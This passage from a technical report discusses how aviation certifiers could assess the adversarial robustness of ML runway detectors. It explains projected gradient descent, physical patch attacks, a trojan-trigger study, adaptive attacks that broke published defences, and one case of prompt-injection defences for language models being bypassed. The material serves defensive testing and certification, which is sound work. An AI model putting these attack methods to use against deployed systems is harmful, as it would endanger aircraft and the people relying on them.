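*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, suggests a way around the dispute. Pai argues that when small changes break a model, the developers defined the ODD and its inputs inadequately, just as DO-178C treats fragile software as a sign of inadequate requirements. The remedy is to write the missing requirement that the detector report the runway under every change of up to 0.02 per pixel. An adversarial failure within that limit then violates a written requirement, however it is classified. This seems the best answer available, but ordinary tests cannot check every change,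 and no requirement covers what the detector does beyond 0.02.

### Structural coverage

The toy detector's code is a loop that multiplies and adds, followed by one comparison with zero. Testing it with two pictures, one that scores above zero and one that scores below, executes every line and both outcomes of the only decision. Because that decision has a single condition, the same two tests also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the coverage measure for level A software.

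Even for a real network, one test case can reach 100% code coverage, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. In many designs, each neuron adds up its inputs, passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. One line of code inside a loop does this for all the neurons, so a single picture that makes some sums positive and others negative exercises both branches of that line.

Engineers could use a finer measure that requires testing every combination of neurons being on or off. But a small network with 300 of these neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to test. A measure coarse enough to complete gives the certifier almost no information about the network's behaviour.

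Structural coverage analysis is meant to expose missing requirements and code that traces to no requirement, not to prove that outputs are correct. It still does this for the ordinary software around the network, and would expose a muting line that a programmer left in the routine that prepares the images. But the network's learned behaviour is in its weights, which are data. Cofer points out that neither a weight nor a line of the network's code represents a design choice that anyone could trace to a requirement, so coverage of the network can't reveal a missing requirement or a gap in the training data.

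The natural reply is to measure how much of the input space the tests cover, as Cofer recommends for simple components. If a collision-avoidance network has five numerical inputs and a tester divides each into 100 steps, a computer can test all ten billion combinations. The tester can then analyze how steeply the network's output can change to bound what may happen between the steps.

Engineers cannot feasibly measure coverage of images at the pixel level, so Cofer asks whether they could count scenarios instead, such as combinations of runway, weather, light and distance. Such a count would show if the training data contained no wet runways at dusk, but it would miss adversarial inputs, because an altered image and its original show the same runway in the same weather and so count as the same scenario. Components that process images do not yet have a coverage measure for adversarial inputs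 comparable to MC/DC for branches in code.

### The meanings of "robustness"

An applicant who tells a certifier that a component is robust may be making any of several claims.

| Source | Meaning of robustness | Where a tiny, chosen change belongs |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, as Vidot and colleagues summarise it | Correct operation despite abnormal inputs and conditions | No clear place, since every altered pixel value is normal |
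| EASA, Concept Paper Issue 2 | Acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions | Robustness |
| Cofer | Acceptable behaviour near the edge of the ODD | Stability |
| FAA, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report | Not on the agency's list of model characteristics | Sensitivity, the change in output when the input changes |
| Pai | A low share of errors caused by abnormal or altered inputs | Robustness, as part of the overall error rate |

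Cofer's usage has the advantage of matching existing practice, because inputs at the edge of the ODD resemble the abnormal inputs that DO-178C testers already use, such as an altitude of 70,000 feet. A tiny change, by contrast, leaves the input close to the training examples. EASA separates the terms by cause, with everyday sensor noise under stability and attacks under robustness. Its usage has also changed. In 2021 Vidot and colleagues reported that EASA called a system robust if it gave the same output for any input within a region, which is close to the formula for local robustness.

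These differences could let an adversarial input go undetected. Suppose a manufacturer adopts Cofer's definitions and uses EASA's tests, checking stability with sensor noise and robustness with fog and snow. It then has evidence for both properties, but nobody has searched for a harmful change to the input.

The certifier can avoid confusion over the word "robustness" by asking which set of perturbations the claim considers, which outputs are acceptable, and whether the claim holds for every perturbation in the set or only most of them. The last question separates adversarial robustness from tolerance of noise, since an attacker needs only one perturbation that produces an unacceptable output.

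### Failure rates and an attacker's choice

Engineers combine failure rates in safety assessments. Machine learning seems to suit this better than ordinary software does, because testers can measure how often a network is wrong. Pai gives the example of a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. A network examines 12 successive camera pictures, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai starts from a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour, and derives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. The network is allowed to miss one picture in ten. If the misses are independent, it will miss seven or more of the 12 pictures about five times in 100,000, which is well within the limit.

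If someone sticks a pattern on the sign that stops the network from reading it, the pattern appears in all 12 pictures. The network then tends to miss the sign in all of them together, and the system fails on nearly every pass. Pai acknowledges that successive pictures are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is good enough for setting the requirement, though not for verifying it. The method also assumes that no adversarial changes enter the pictures while the system prepares them, and Pai leaves robustness to future work.

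Independence is only part of the trouble. Pai defines a model's probability of failure as

> Pr(failure) = the sum of Pr(x) over all inputs x that the model gets wrong,

where Pr(x) is how often the input x occurs in service. Adversarial inputs hardly ever occur by chance, so a model with vast numbers of them can still have an excellent failure rate. An attacker leaves the model alone and changes Pr(x), by making a rare input appear on demand. EASA wants an applicant's performance figures to give a conservative estimate of how often the component fails, but concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging".

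Safety engineers have good reason to insist on rates. They need a common scale to combine the detector, the camera and the power supply in one calculation, and to tell which weakness most deserves their money. Security engineers use a different scale. Under EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), risk combines the severity of an attack with its difficulty. A practice on the same kind of threat from the standards body ASTM (2023) defines an assessment as "an evaluation based upon engineering judgment". A rating such as "severe but difficult" is sensible, but engineers can't add it to a rate such as 10⁻⁵ per hour.

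DO-178C contains the best reply. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so an adversarial weakness is present from the first flight, just as the error in the altitude alert was present before a "not a number" input exposed it. Nobody assigns a failure rate to that error. A certifier can likewise assume that the attack happens and demand more assurance the worse its effect on the aircraft would be. The comparison fails at correcting the weakness, because a programmer can fix the altitude alert with one extra line, but nobody knows how to rid an image-recognition network of every adversarial input. The applicant therefore has to say which adversarial inputs matter.

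### Deriving epsilon for a runway detector

An applicant would like to use the aircraft's safety requirements to calculate the size of the changes that matter, since certifiers trust derived numbers. The toy runway detector shows, with illustrative figures, how much of this calculation is possible.

If missing a runway without the crew noticing is classed as a major failure condition, its target is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. With one approach per flight hour and half of that rate allocated to the detector, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁶ missed runways per approach. If the system confirms the runway on six detections out of 12, as in Pai's example, then by the same calculation the detector can miss about 7% of pictures. The choices made at each step are the usual ones, and another engineer can check them.

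None of this has produced an epsilon, the largest input change the detector must withstand. The 7% limits only how often the detector may be wrong.

The applicant can derive ε for sensor noise by measuring the camera. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.003. Then ε = 0.02 contains the changes to all 10,000 pixels in all but about one picture in four million. This noise moves the toy detector's score by about 0.003, which is harmless when a runway scores +1. But the detector is robust only for ε below 0.01, so it fails a requirement of 0.02. The derived requirement is therefore far stricter than the noise justifies, and the applicant has still not considered an attacker.

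An attacker on the data link between camera and computer could replace the whole image, so ε = 1, and no detector could find the runway if the attacker sent a black image. If the aircraft authenticates its image data and the attacker cannot get in, ε = 0. Neither the failure condition nor its target gives a reason to choose a value in between. Researchers often choose ε so that a person would not notice the change, which makes sense when a person will see the image. On an approach, the pilots look out of the window rather than at the detector's input, so the attacker has little need to be subtle. The applicant could defend a middle value by showing that another part of the system catches larger changes, but that value would then come from the system's design.

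A painted board beside the runway needs a different perturbation set, in which a patch of pixels can take any brightness. Suppose each pixel covers one metre at a distance of one kilometre. A board three metres square, facing the aircraft, fills about nine pixels at one kilometre, 100 at 300 metres and 225 at 200 metres. With weights of 0.01, changing 100 pixels can lower the score by less than 1, so a picture that scores +1 stays positive at 300 metres. At 200 metres the board could make the score negative. The pixel counts follow from geometry once the board's size is set, but to set it, somebody has to judge what a person could put up near a runway before airport staff took it down.

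The applicant cannot justify reusing the 7% and proving robustness for only 93% of pictures, because a board that fools the detector in seven of the 12 pictures makes the system miss the runway on every approach for as long as the board stands. To stay within 5 × 10⁻⁶, the applicant would need to know that such a board is present on fewer than one approach in 200,000, and nobody knows how common such boards are. The safety requirements determine how serious a missed runway is and how much effort the detector needs, but epsilon comes from the threat model, which a person has to choose and defend.

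### Safety, security and the painted marking

The FAA's safety guidance, as noted earlier, leaves sabotage out of the external events that engineers must consider. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014) extends certification from failures and errors to "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". The definition includes malware and the "logical effects of external systems", but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. The security process therefore covers forged image data inside the aircraft, but a false marking painted on a taxiway may fall outside both processes.

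The same exclusion appears in the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Its list of sources of vulnerability includes maintenance laptops, USB devices and GPS data, but not cameras. The FAA leaves attacks that require physical access to an aircraft, such as cutting wires or contaminating fuel, to other federal agencies. However, someone could try to mislead an aircraft's camera by painting markings 50 metres from the runway, without access to the aircraft.

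On an ordinary reading, paint is outside the security process because it is physical, not electronic. A projected image is harder to classify. A projector is an external system, and its light carries false information through the camera's lens much as a forged GPS signal does through an antenna, which is a reason to include it. But a certifier might compare the projector with a jammer, which also directs energy at a sensor. The FAA prints two slightly different versions of the definition. One excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", while the other, from an RTCA glossary, treats jamming as an example of a physical attack. Under the glossary's wording, projection looks more like something the rule excludes.

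There are good reasons to keep the safety and security processes separate. Judging an attacker's abilities takes different knowledge from judging a valve's failure rate, and security findings often have to stay secret, while many people need to read safety arguments. Fences and patrols may also be a cheaper defense than a better network against someone painting misleading markings. But the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) warned that committees writing ML standards were guarding against unintentional errors and ignoring attacks, and that existing security standards would not fully protect an aircraft with ML components. The association, which represents US manufacturers, urged the joint committee to cover security in the first issue of its standard, but the committee left it out. The paper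 itself concentrates on tampered training data, biased models, stolen models and ways of bypassing a model, and does not discuss images that a model processes normally but gets wrong.

A safety team can close much of the gap by sorting cases by their effect. The detector can't distinguish a vandal's board from a contractor's tarpaulin, so the team can include unexpected markings and lights in the perturbation set without estimating anyone's intentions. It will still need security specialists, because an attacker searches for a pattern that fools the detector, whereas a tarpaulin does so only by chance. The team would learn little about the attacker from testing with tarpaulins alone. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025), its guidance on how aviation authorities manage information security, already calls for similar cooperation, with security and safety expertise combined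 in most of the processes involved.

Road-vehicle standards distinguish more finely between types of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough, as when a camera system misreads a dirty sign, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components. Deliberate attacks belong to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, under which engineers rate how feasible an attack is. A network that misreads a slightly altered sign is an ISO 21448 problem if the alteration was accidental. A deliberate alteration fits awkwardly under ISO/SAE 21434, because that standard concerns the vehicle's own electronics. Aviation could borrow the category of functions that work as designed but not well enough, though this would not settle who is responsible for deliberate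 alterations or what value of epsilon to require. Pai found that road-vehicle researchers give examples of robustness requirements but explain only to a limited extent how the values follow from safety objectives.

### The case that a closed aircraft has little to fear

One can reasonably argue that all this matters little in practice. An airliner's computers sit behind locked panels, and an intruder who reached them could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels. Vidot and colleagues, two of whom worked at Airbus, expect manufacturers to restrict access to models and training data, which hampers both white-box and black-box attackers. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. People who want to endanger a landing also have cruder tools, such as lasers and drones.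 Fog and snow are certain to occur, so an applicant with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on handling them.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from aircraft with almost no ML components to attack. GAO also warns that avionics are increasingly connected to other systems, which gives attackers more opportunities.

Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection against attack. Vidot and colleagues describe a "no-box" attack by Li and colleagues, in which the attacker cannot query the target model and has only a few example images, none of them from its training data. Li's team trained a substitute model on those images, used it to design alterations, and fooled image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Vidot and colleagues also report that Kurakin and colleagues showed altered images to a classifier through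 a camera and found it still vulnerable, though they had designed the alterations using the model itself, which an outsider could not do. Neither experiment involved an aircraft on approach, where distance and angle change by the second, so the results show that such attacks are possible in principle but not how difficult they would be at an airport.

The argument is convincing against an attacker who wants to change pixels inside the aircraft. It is much weaker against one who changes the scene, because a camera has to take in the outside world, and it weakens further as pilots do less of the visual monitoring themselves. Where the argument holds, the applicant should include it in the threat model. A certifier can check a claim about locks, authentication and who holds copies of the weights more easily than a claim that nobody would bother to attack.

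### A fixed design and improving attacks

An authority approves one version of a design, and the applicant must account for every later change. Much of aviation's safety depends on this discipline, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. An aircraft type may fly for 30 years or more, but attack methods change much faster. Vidot and colleagues trace these methods from one that alters an image in a single step to versions that repeat the step, and to others that often find smaller harmful changes. They also observe that training a network to resist changes measured by one norm, such as small changes to every pixel, often gives less protection against changes measured by another. A component that withstood every attack known at approval may fail against one published months later.

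Aviation has procedures for security problems found after approval. Under AMC 20-42, operators should report security incidents to the designer, who should consider whether an incident could have been an attack. The designer should also assess threats that nobody foresaw at approval. If such a threat is unacceptable, the designer tells operators and the authority what to do about it. For conventional software, the remedy is usually a corrected version.

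These procedures fit an ML component less well. After retraining a network, the applicant has to repeat much of the verification, and the aircraft may fly for months in the meantime. AMC 20-42 also applies only to electronic interaction, so it is unclear whether a designer must act on a newly published paint pattern. An attack may also go unrecognised, because a runway missed due to a painted board looks to the crew like any other missed runway. EASA asks applicants to decide which data the aircraft should record to monitor safety in service. If that data includes the camera images, engineers can check them for the board afterwards.

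If an applicant proves mathematically that a frozen network withstands every change in a perturbation set, no later attack can overturn the result, although people may come to think the set too small. But a record of failed attacks loses value as soon as someone finds a better attack. An authority could therefore approve the design together with a schedule for reviewing the threat model and a fallback in case a review finds the design no longer acceptable. If a runway detector only advises the pilots, the airline can turn it off and the crew can find the runway themselves. No crew can take over from a component that lands an aircraft with nobody on board, so its designers have to build the fallback into the aircraft before approval.

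## Evidence from testing: attacking the component before approval

The most direct way to find out whether someone can fool an ML component is to try. Before approval, testers working for the applicant choose a set of pictures, search the perturbation set around each one for a change that makes the output unacceptable, and count how often they find one. Finding such a change proves that it exists, because anyone can feed the altered picture to the network and see the wrong output. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

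### Projected gradient descent

Testers who have the weights usually start with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues (2018) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD uses slopes. The slope for a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Training software already calculates slopes for the weights, so a tester needs little new code to get them for the pixels. One step of the attack is

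> xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇s(xₖ)) )

Here xₖ is the picture after k steps, and ∇s(xₖ) is the list of slopes for that picture. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and α is the size of the step. If a pixel's brightness is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π sets it to the nearest allowed value.

In the toy runway detector example, a picture starts with a score of +1, and the tester uses ε = 0.02 and α = 0.004. A pixel with brightness 0.400 and weight +0.01 has a positive slope, so the first step darkens it to 0.396. The step moves each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.004 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by 0.00004, so together they reduce it from 1 to 0.6. The second step reduces it to 0.2 and the third to −0.2, so the detector misses the runway although no pixel has changed by more than 0.012. If the tester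 continued, the pixel that started at 0.400 would reach 0.380 after five steps. A sixth step would take it to 0.376, outside the perturbation set, and the projection would return it to 0.380.

The toy detector's slopes never change, so a single step of 0.02 (the fast gradient sign method) would have worked just as well. In a neural network the slopes change as the picture does, so the tester recalculates them at every step. The search can also get stuck at a picture where every small step raises the score, even though a much lower score exists elsewhere in the perturbation set. Testers therefore restart from several random points. With 1,000 pictures, 100 steps and ten restarts, the computer calculates the slopes a million times, which can be done overnight for a network of modest size.

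### Searching without the weights

An applicant who buys a ready-made network may never see its weights. A tester can still estimate the slopes by brightening one pixel at a time and watching the score, but on the toy detector this takes 10,000 trials for each step. Random search often needs fewer trials. The tester changes a block of pixels, keeps the change if the score falls, and otherwise tries another block.

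Such methods also work on a whole system, including tracking and filtering code that has no useful gradients. *AutoODD* (2025) describes a search of this kind on AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images for collision avoidance. The search varies conditions such as weather and background instead of individual pixels, and uses earlier results to choose what to test next. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, proposed a similar search for a small twin-engine aircraft in a flight simulator. They used a tool called Breach to look for approaches that violate landing specifications, which they had checked against real flight data. Failures found this way could occur without an attacker, so the applicant can't dismiss them by arguing that locked avionics bays keep attackers out.

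### Physical patches

To make a pattern on the ground work throughout an approach, attackers paste it into many simulated views with different sizes, angles and lighting, and adjust it to lower the average score across them. This method, called expectation over transformation, is PGD applied to that average instead of to the score for a single picture.

Most published trials close to aviation test cameras that look down at vehicles. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), patches cut the detectors' average precision by up to 87.86% when the attacker knew the model and up to 85.48% otherwise. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports a trial in which printed patches on or around cars lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 25% to 85%. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management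 (UTM)* (2026) reports success rates above 80% for printed patches against small drones' vision systems.

These figures don't transfer directly to a runway detector, because an approach camera sees the ground at a shallow angle and, at first, from several kilometres away. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that distance and changes of scale make patches harder to use from the air than at street level. It also found that adding simulated weather while designing a patch did not necessarily improve it. The small difference between the two 2022 benchmark figures is more worrying for aviation, because it adds to the evidence that secrecy does little to protect a detector. An applicant could repeat the procedure on its own detector by designing a pattern in simulation, printing it at full size and flying past it. There is no standard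 test to copy, since even small drones lack a benchmark that includes physical attacks, according to the 2026 review.

### Experiments on landing, taxiing and collision avoidance

Researchers have published few optimised attacks on runway detectors. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes the new version of the main open dataset of runway images, mentions only one adversarial study among the work built on the dataset.

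In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) trained a large image network to estimate six quantities, such as distance along the track and roll angle. They tested it on 2,221 synthetic and 103 real pictures, then on versions altered by seven attacks, including PGD. The average error rose only from 19.5% to 21.4% on the synthetic pictures and from 26.3% to 29.0% on the real ones. But the same attack algorithms produced the altered pictures for both training and testing, so the network may have learned to resist only those attacks. The network also used a partly random calculation on the adversarial pictures during training, and a tester would want to know whether randomness was distorting the attackers' gradients. A certifier would learn more from an attack designed after the network was finished.

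Tests of ordinary disturbances are more common, and they are easier to make thorough because few quantities vary. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) examines a detector that finds the four corners of a runway, and varies only the camera's roll angle and the contrast. A tester can cover the ranges of these two quantities in fine steps, which is impossible with 10,000 pixels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,212 landing pictures with changed brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and sensor noise, each at three severities. It compares monitors that catch a detector's errors, but an applicant could use the same disturbances to test robustness.

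Small errors can matter more when the output steers the aircraft. In a simulation in *SAVER* (2024), a network estimated a taxiing Cessna's position from a wing camera while random noise disturbed every pixel. The aircraft started five metres off the centreline and taxied 100 metres. The controller could not achieve a 90% likelihood of bringing it within one metre of the line. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), which covers the same taxiing task, the designers shrank each picture to 8 by 16 pixels, partly in the hope of making attacks harder. This makes sense, since the toy detector was much harder to fool on a patch of four pixels.

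This kind of testing misses some attacks, such as triggers hidden in training data, because a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to include it in the perturbation set. In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025), a network trained on data containing a hidden trigger was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 73.3% accurate on images containing the trigger.

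### What the MLEAP project found

EASA set up the MLEAP project to find concrete ways of meeting its learning assurance objectives, including LM-13. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells Saimple, one of the proof tools the project tested. The table gives the main robustness results from the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

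| Task | Mathematical analysis | Tests under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in an aircraft's skin (YOLOv5, 21 million weights) | 48 pictures; every detection survived changes of one brightness step around the dent; no useful result for larger changes | 522 pictures; blur defeated detection of one dent class at most levels; motion blur and brightening defeated both classes |
| Transcribing air traffic speech (Kaldi and Wav2Vec) | One recording; two words survived slight noise; the hardware gave out before the analysis found a limit | 3,595 recordings; both models coped fairly well until the speech was about a quarter shorter |
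| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu, 45 small networks) | Seven of ten safety properties proved; counterexamples for the other three | None, because the consortium considered them unnecessary |

For the dent detector, the two columns describe different networks. The original was slow to analyse, so the consortium replaced one of its mathematical functions and retrained it. The replacement scored 14.64% average precision on one class of dent, compared with 66.91% for the original. A proof about the replacement is not evidence about the original, which failed the blur tests. The proof is also narrow. It covers changes of at most one brightness step per pixel, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a fifth of the ε used for the toy detector. Within that limit, though, it covers far more pictures than any test could, since a 50-by-50-pixel patch with three possible values per pixel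 has 3²⁵⁰⁰ variants.

The worst speech result came from unaltered recordings of German, Swiss German and Swiss French speakers. The Kaldi model's word error rate on these was between 88% and 91%, or about nine errors for every ten words, compared with the project's target of 10%. An applicant with that result should improve the model's handling of accents before commissioning adversarial attacks.

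ACAS Xu shows what proof can achieve for networks with few inputs. Each network receives five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and chooses one of five steering advisories. The consortium reasoned that if proof covers the whole ODD, nobody needs to test rare conditions separately. This holds only where the proofs succeed. For one property, the consortium found 35 counterexamples, and its tool does not report how much of the input range is unsafe. More networks violate this property than any other, according to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023).

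Someone also has to judge whether a counterexample is important. *DeepSafe* (2017) grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs to an ACAS Xu network into clusters and searched each for a point where the network gave different advice. It found such points in six clusters. Specialists in the system confirmed that the adversarial inputs were valid but considered them border cases of little importance. This is plausible, since the advice has to change somewhere, but someone has to examine each case to confirm it.

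None of the consortium's LM-13 tests used an optimised attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). The consortium recommends using statistical methods to explore the borders of the operational design domain (ODD), or having experts devise dangerous scenarios. So MLEAP helps an applicant plan tests with fog and blur, but does not specify how strong an adversarial test should be or when the tester may stop.

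### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Suppose the toy detector's designer adds a step that rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so almost every slope is zero. With no slope to follow, PGD leaves the picture unchanged. The tester reports that the attack failed on every picture.

The detector is as weak as before. If brightness values are evenly spread, a change of 0.02 pushes about 40% of the pixels over a rounding boundary, and each of those pixels changes by 0.05. The average change is therefore still 0.02 per pixel, and the score still falls by about 2. A tester who knows about the rounding can calculate the slopes as if it were absent, then try the resulting picture on the real detector. This is an adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed around a particular defence. Converting a network to whole-number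 arithmetic for an aircraft's onboard computer is also a form of rounding, so a tester who runs PGD only on the converted network may find nothing simply because of the rounding.

Between 2016 and 2020, many published defences failed in much this way. Papernot and colleagues (2016) proposed defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the outputs of a first, and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5% on one network. A year later, Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded every time against this defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on making slopes useless or misleading, and its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

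Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks of their own, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences whose designers had attempted such tests, and broke them all. The designers were competent and had published their methods for others to check, but they had stopped looking for weaknesses too soon. The same has happened with language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

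Benchmarks have made comparisons more reliable. RobustBench, a public ranking that began in 2020, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that has no access to slopes. On its best-known test, which uses small photographs in ten classes and ε of about 0.03, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack. Madry's network had reached about 46% against a weaker attack in 2018. That is progress, but the newer network still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked pictures, on a task far simpler than finding a runway in rain. Designers can also tailor a defence to a fixed set of attacks, so a good ranking does not replace testing with an attack designed for the particular network.

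### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage is almost uninformative for a neural network, so researchers have looked for a substitute that would at least show when testing is incomplete. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. If the tests activate 270 of a network's 300 neurons, coverage is 90%, and the tester looks for images that activate the other 30.

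The result depends heavily on the threshold. The MLEAP Consortium measured activation in the dent project's network for lightning-strike damage. At a threshold of 0.1, nearly all the units it examined in the middle of the network counted as active. When the threshold was 0.55, the first half of the network was mostly inactive on the same pictures. The consortium advised against relying on any single threshold. It used the measure to judge whether its data were representative, not to predict faults.

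Neuron coverage has been a poor predictor of faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) altered an attack so that it also raised neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects and looked less natural. One explanation is that neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, while a network's output depends on their combined activity.

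Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) came closer to aviation practice by adapting MC/DC, the level A measure, to neural networks. Their version requires pairs of tests in which one neuron switches while the rest of its layer stays the same, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. This keeps the form of MC/DC but loses its main benefit, because no requirement corresponds to an individual neuron, so testers can't trace a coverage gap back to one. An applicant might reasonably use these measures to find unusual test images, but a certifier shouldn't accept high coverage as a reason to stop testing.

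### Retraining on the inputs that testers find

EASA suggests adding adversarial inputs to the training data, and this is the defence that has held up best. In adversarial training, the computer attacks each training picture at every stage and trains on the altered version. The aim is to find the weights w that achieve

> min over w of the average, over training pictures x, of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x′) ]

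where the loss L is large when the output is wrong. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training.

Training a network to resist attacks usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. On the same small photographs, Madry's training raised accuracy under attack from under 5% to about 46%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95% to 87%. A similar loss in a runway detector would mean many more misses on every normal approach, in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. The loss has since shrunk. Bartoldson and colleagues' network classifies about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, but it required far more training data and computing.

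Adversarial training with seven attack steps per picture takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. MLEAP's dent detector took four days to train before its final adjustment to aircraft pictures, so adversarial training from the start would take about a month on the same machine. The consortium estimated that even one ordinary training run of the larger speech models would take 2,000 days on its server's main processors.

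Retraining also spoils the test evidence unless the applicant keeps the test data separate from the training data. When a test exposes an error in the altitude alert, the programmer can correct the code and rerun the same test, because the correction applies to every input of that kind. But a network retrained on an altered test picture may memorise that picture. The original differs from it by at most 0.02 per pixel, so the original has in effect entered the training data too. The network will probably pass the next test on both pictures, but the result will show little about how it performs on other runways.

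Developers should therefore attack only training pictures and leave the test pictures to someone else. The tester also needs at least one attack method that the developers did not train against, unlike in the runway study by Li and colleagues, which used the same attack for training and testing. Side effects need careful measurement too. The ACAS Xu repair study compared each repaired network with the original on a large grid of inputs, leaving out the known counterexamples, to see whether the repair had changed advice that was already right.

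### What a certifier could demand

EASA leaves the design of an adversarial test largely to negotiation, so a certifier could usefully settle four points before the test begins.

The first is the threat model, which defines the perturbation sets and the outputs that count as failures. For the runway detector, it might list changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, a printed board three metres square beside the runway, and fog down to a stated visibility. If the applicant could narrow the list after seeing the results, it could remove any perturbation that made the detector fail.

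The certifier should also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of roof patches meant to hide cars from an overhead camera, uses attacks designed without that knowledge to judge what is practical for an attacker, and adaptive attacks to judge how robust the defence is. A certifier needs the adaptive kind most, so the tester should receive the weights, the image-processing code and a description of every defence. To check that the attack itself works, the tester can raise the perturbation limit ε to 1. This allows any picture to be replaced with plain grey, so an attack that still fails on some pictures must be faulty.

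Independence matters more here than in most software tests, because the designers of the broken defences had a strong incentive to stop testing once they got a good result. DO-178C requires independence for many objectives at levels A and B. For adversarial tests, it makes sense at level C too, since the first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983 covers nothing more critical than level C. The tester should hold the test images and record how often the developers have seen results from them.

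Finally, the parties need a stopping rule. They could agree in advance to stop when a tenfold increase in computing yields no more than one new success. Suppose the tester attacks 1,000 pictures. The attack succeeds on 40 with 100 steps each, on 46 with 1,000 steps, and still on 46 with 10,000 steps and more restarts, so the tester could stop there. But the rule must also set aside time for people to invent new attacks. Defensive distillation would probably have passed a rule based on computing alone, since the older attacks did not improve much with more steps, but it failed when two researchers wrote a better attack.

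## Evidence from mathematical proof: formal verification of neural networks

When an attack fails, a better attack might still succeed. Formal verification can rule that out by proving that no input in the perturbation set produces an unacceptable output. The tools that do this, known as verifiers, calculate limits that the network's output cannot cross, because even a small set usually contains too many inputs to try one by one.

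### Bounding a tiny network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which could be the brightness of two pixels. It has two hidden neurons and reports a runway if its score s is above zero:

> h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂
>
> s = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) − 0.25

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the operation, described earlier, that replaces negative numbers with zero. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.55.

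Interval bound propagation replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values, then carries these ranges through the network. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. So h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score can't be lower than 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which proves that the network reports a runway for every input in the set. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

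With ε = 0.2, h₁ can fall to 0.6 and h₂ can rise to 0.6, so the lower limit is −0.25 and the proof fails. Yet the network is robust here too, because its true lowest score is 0.15. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.8, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

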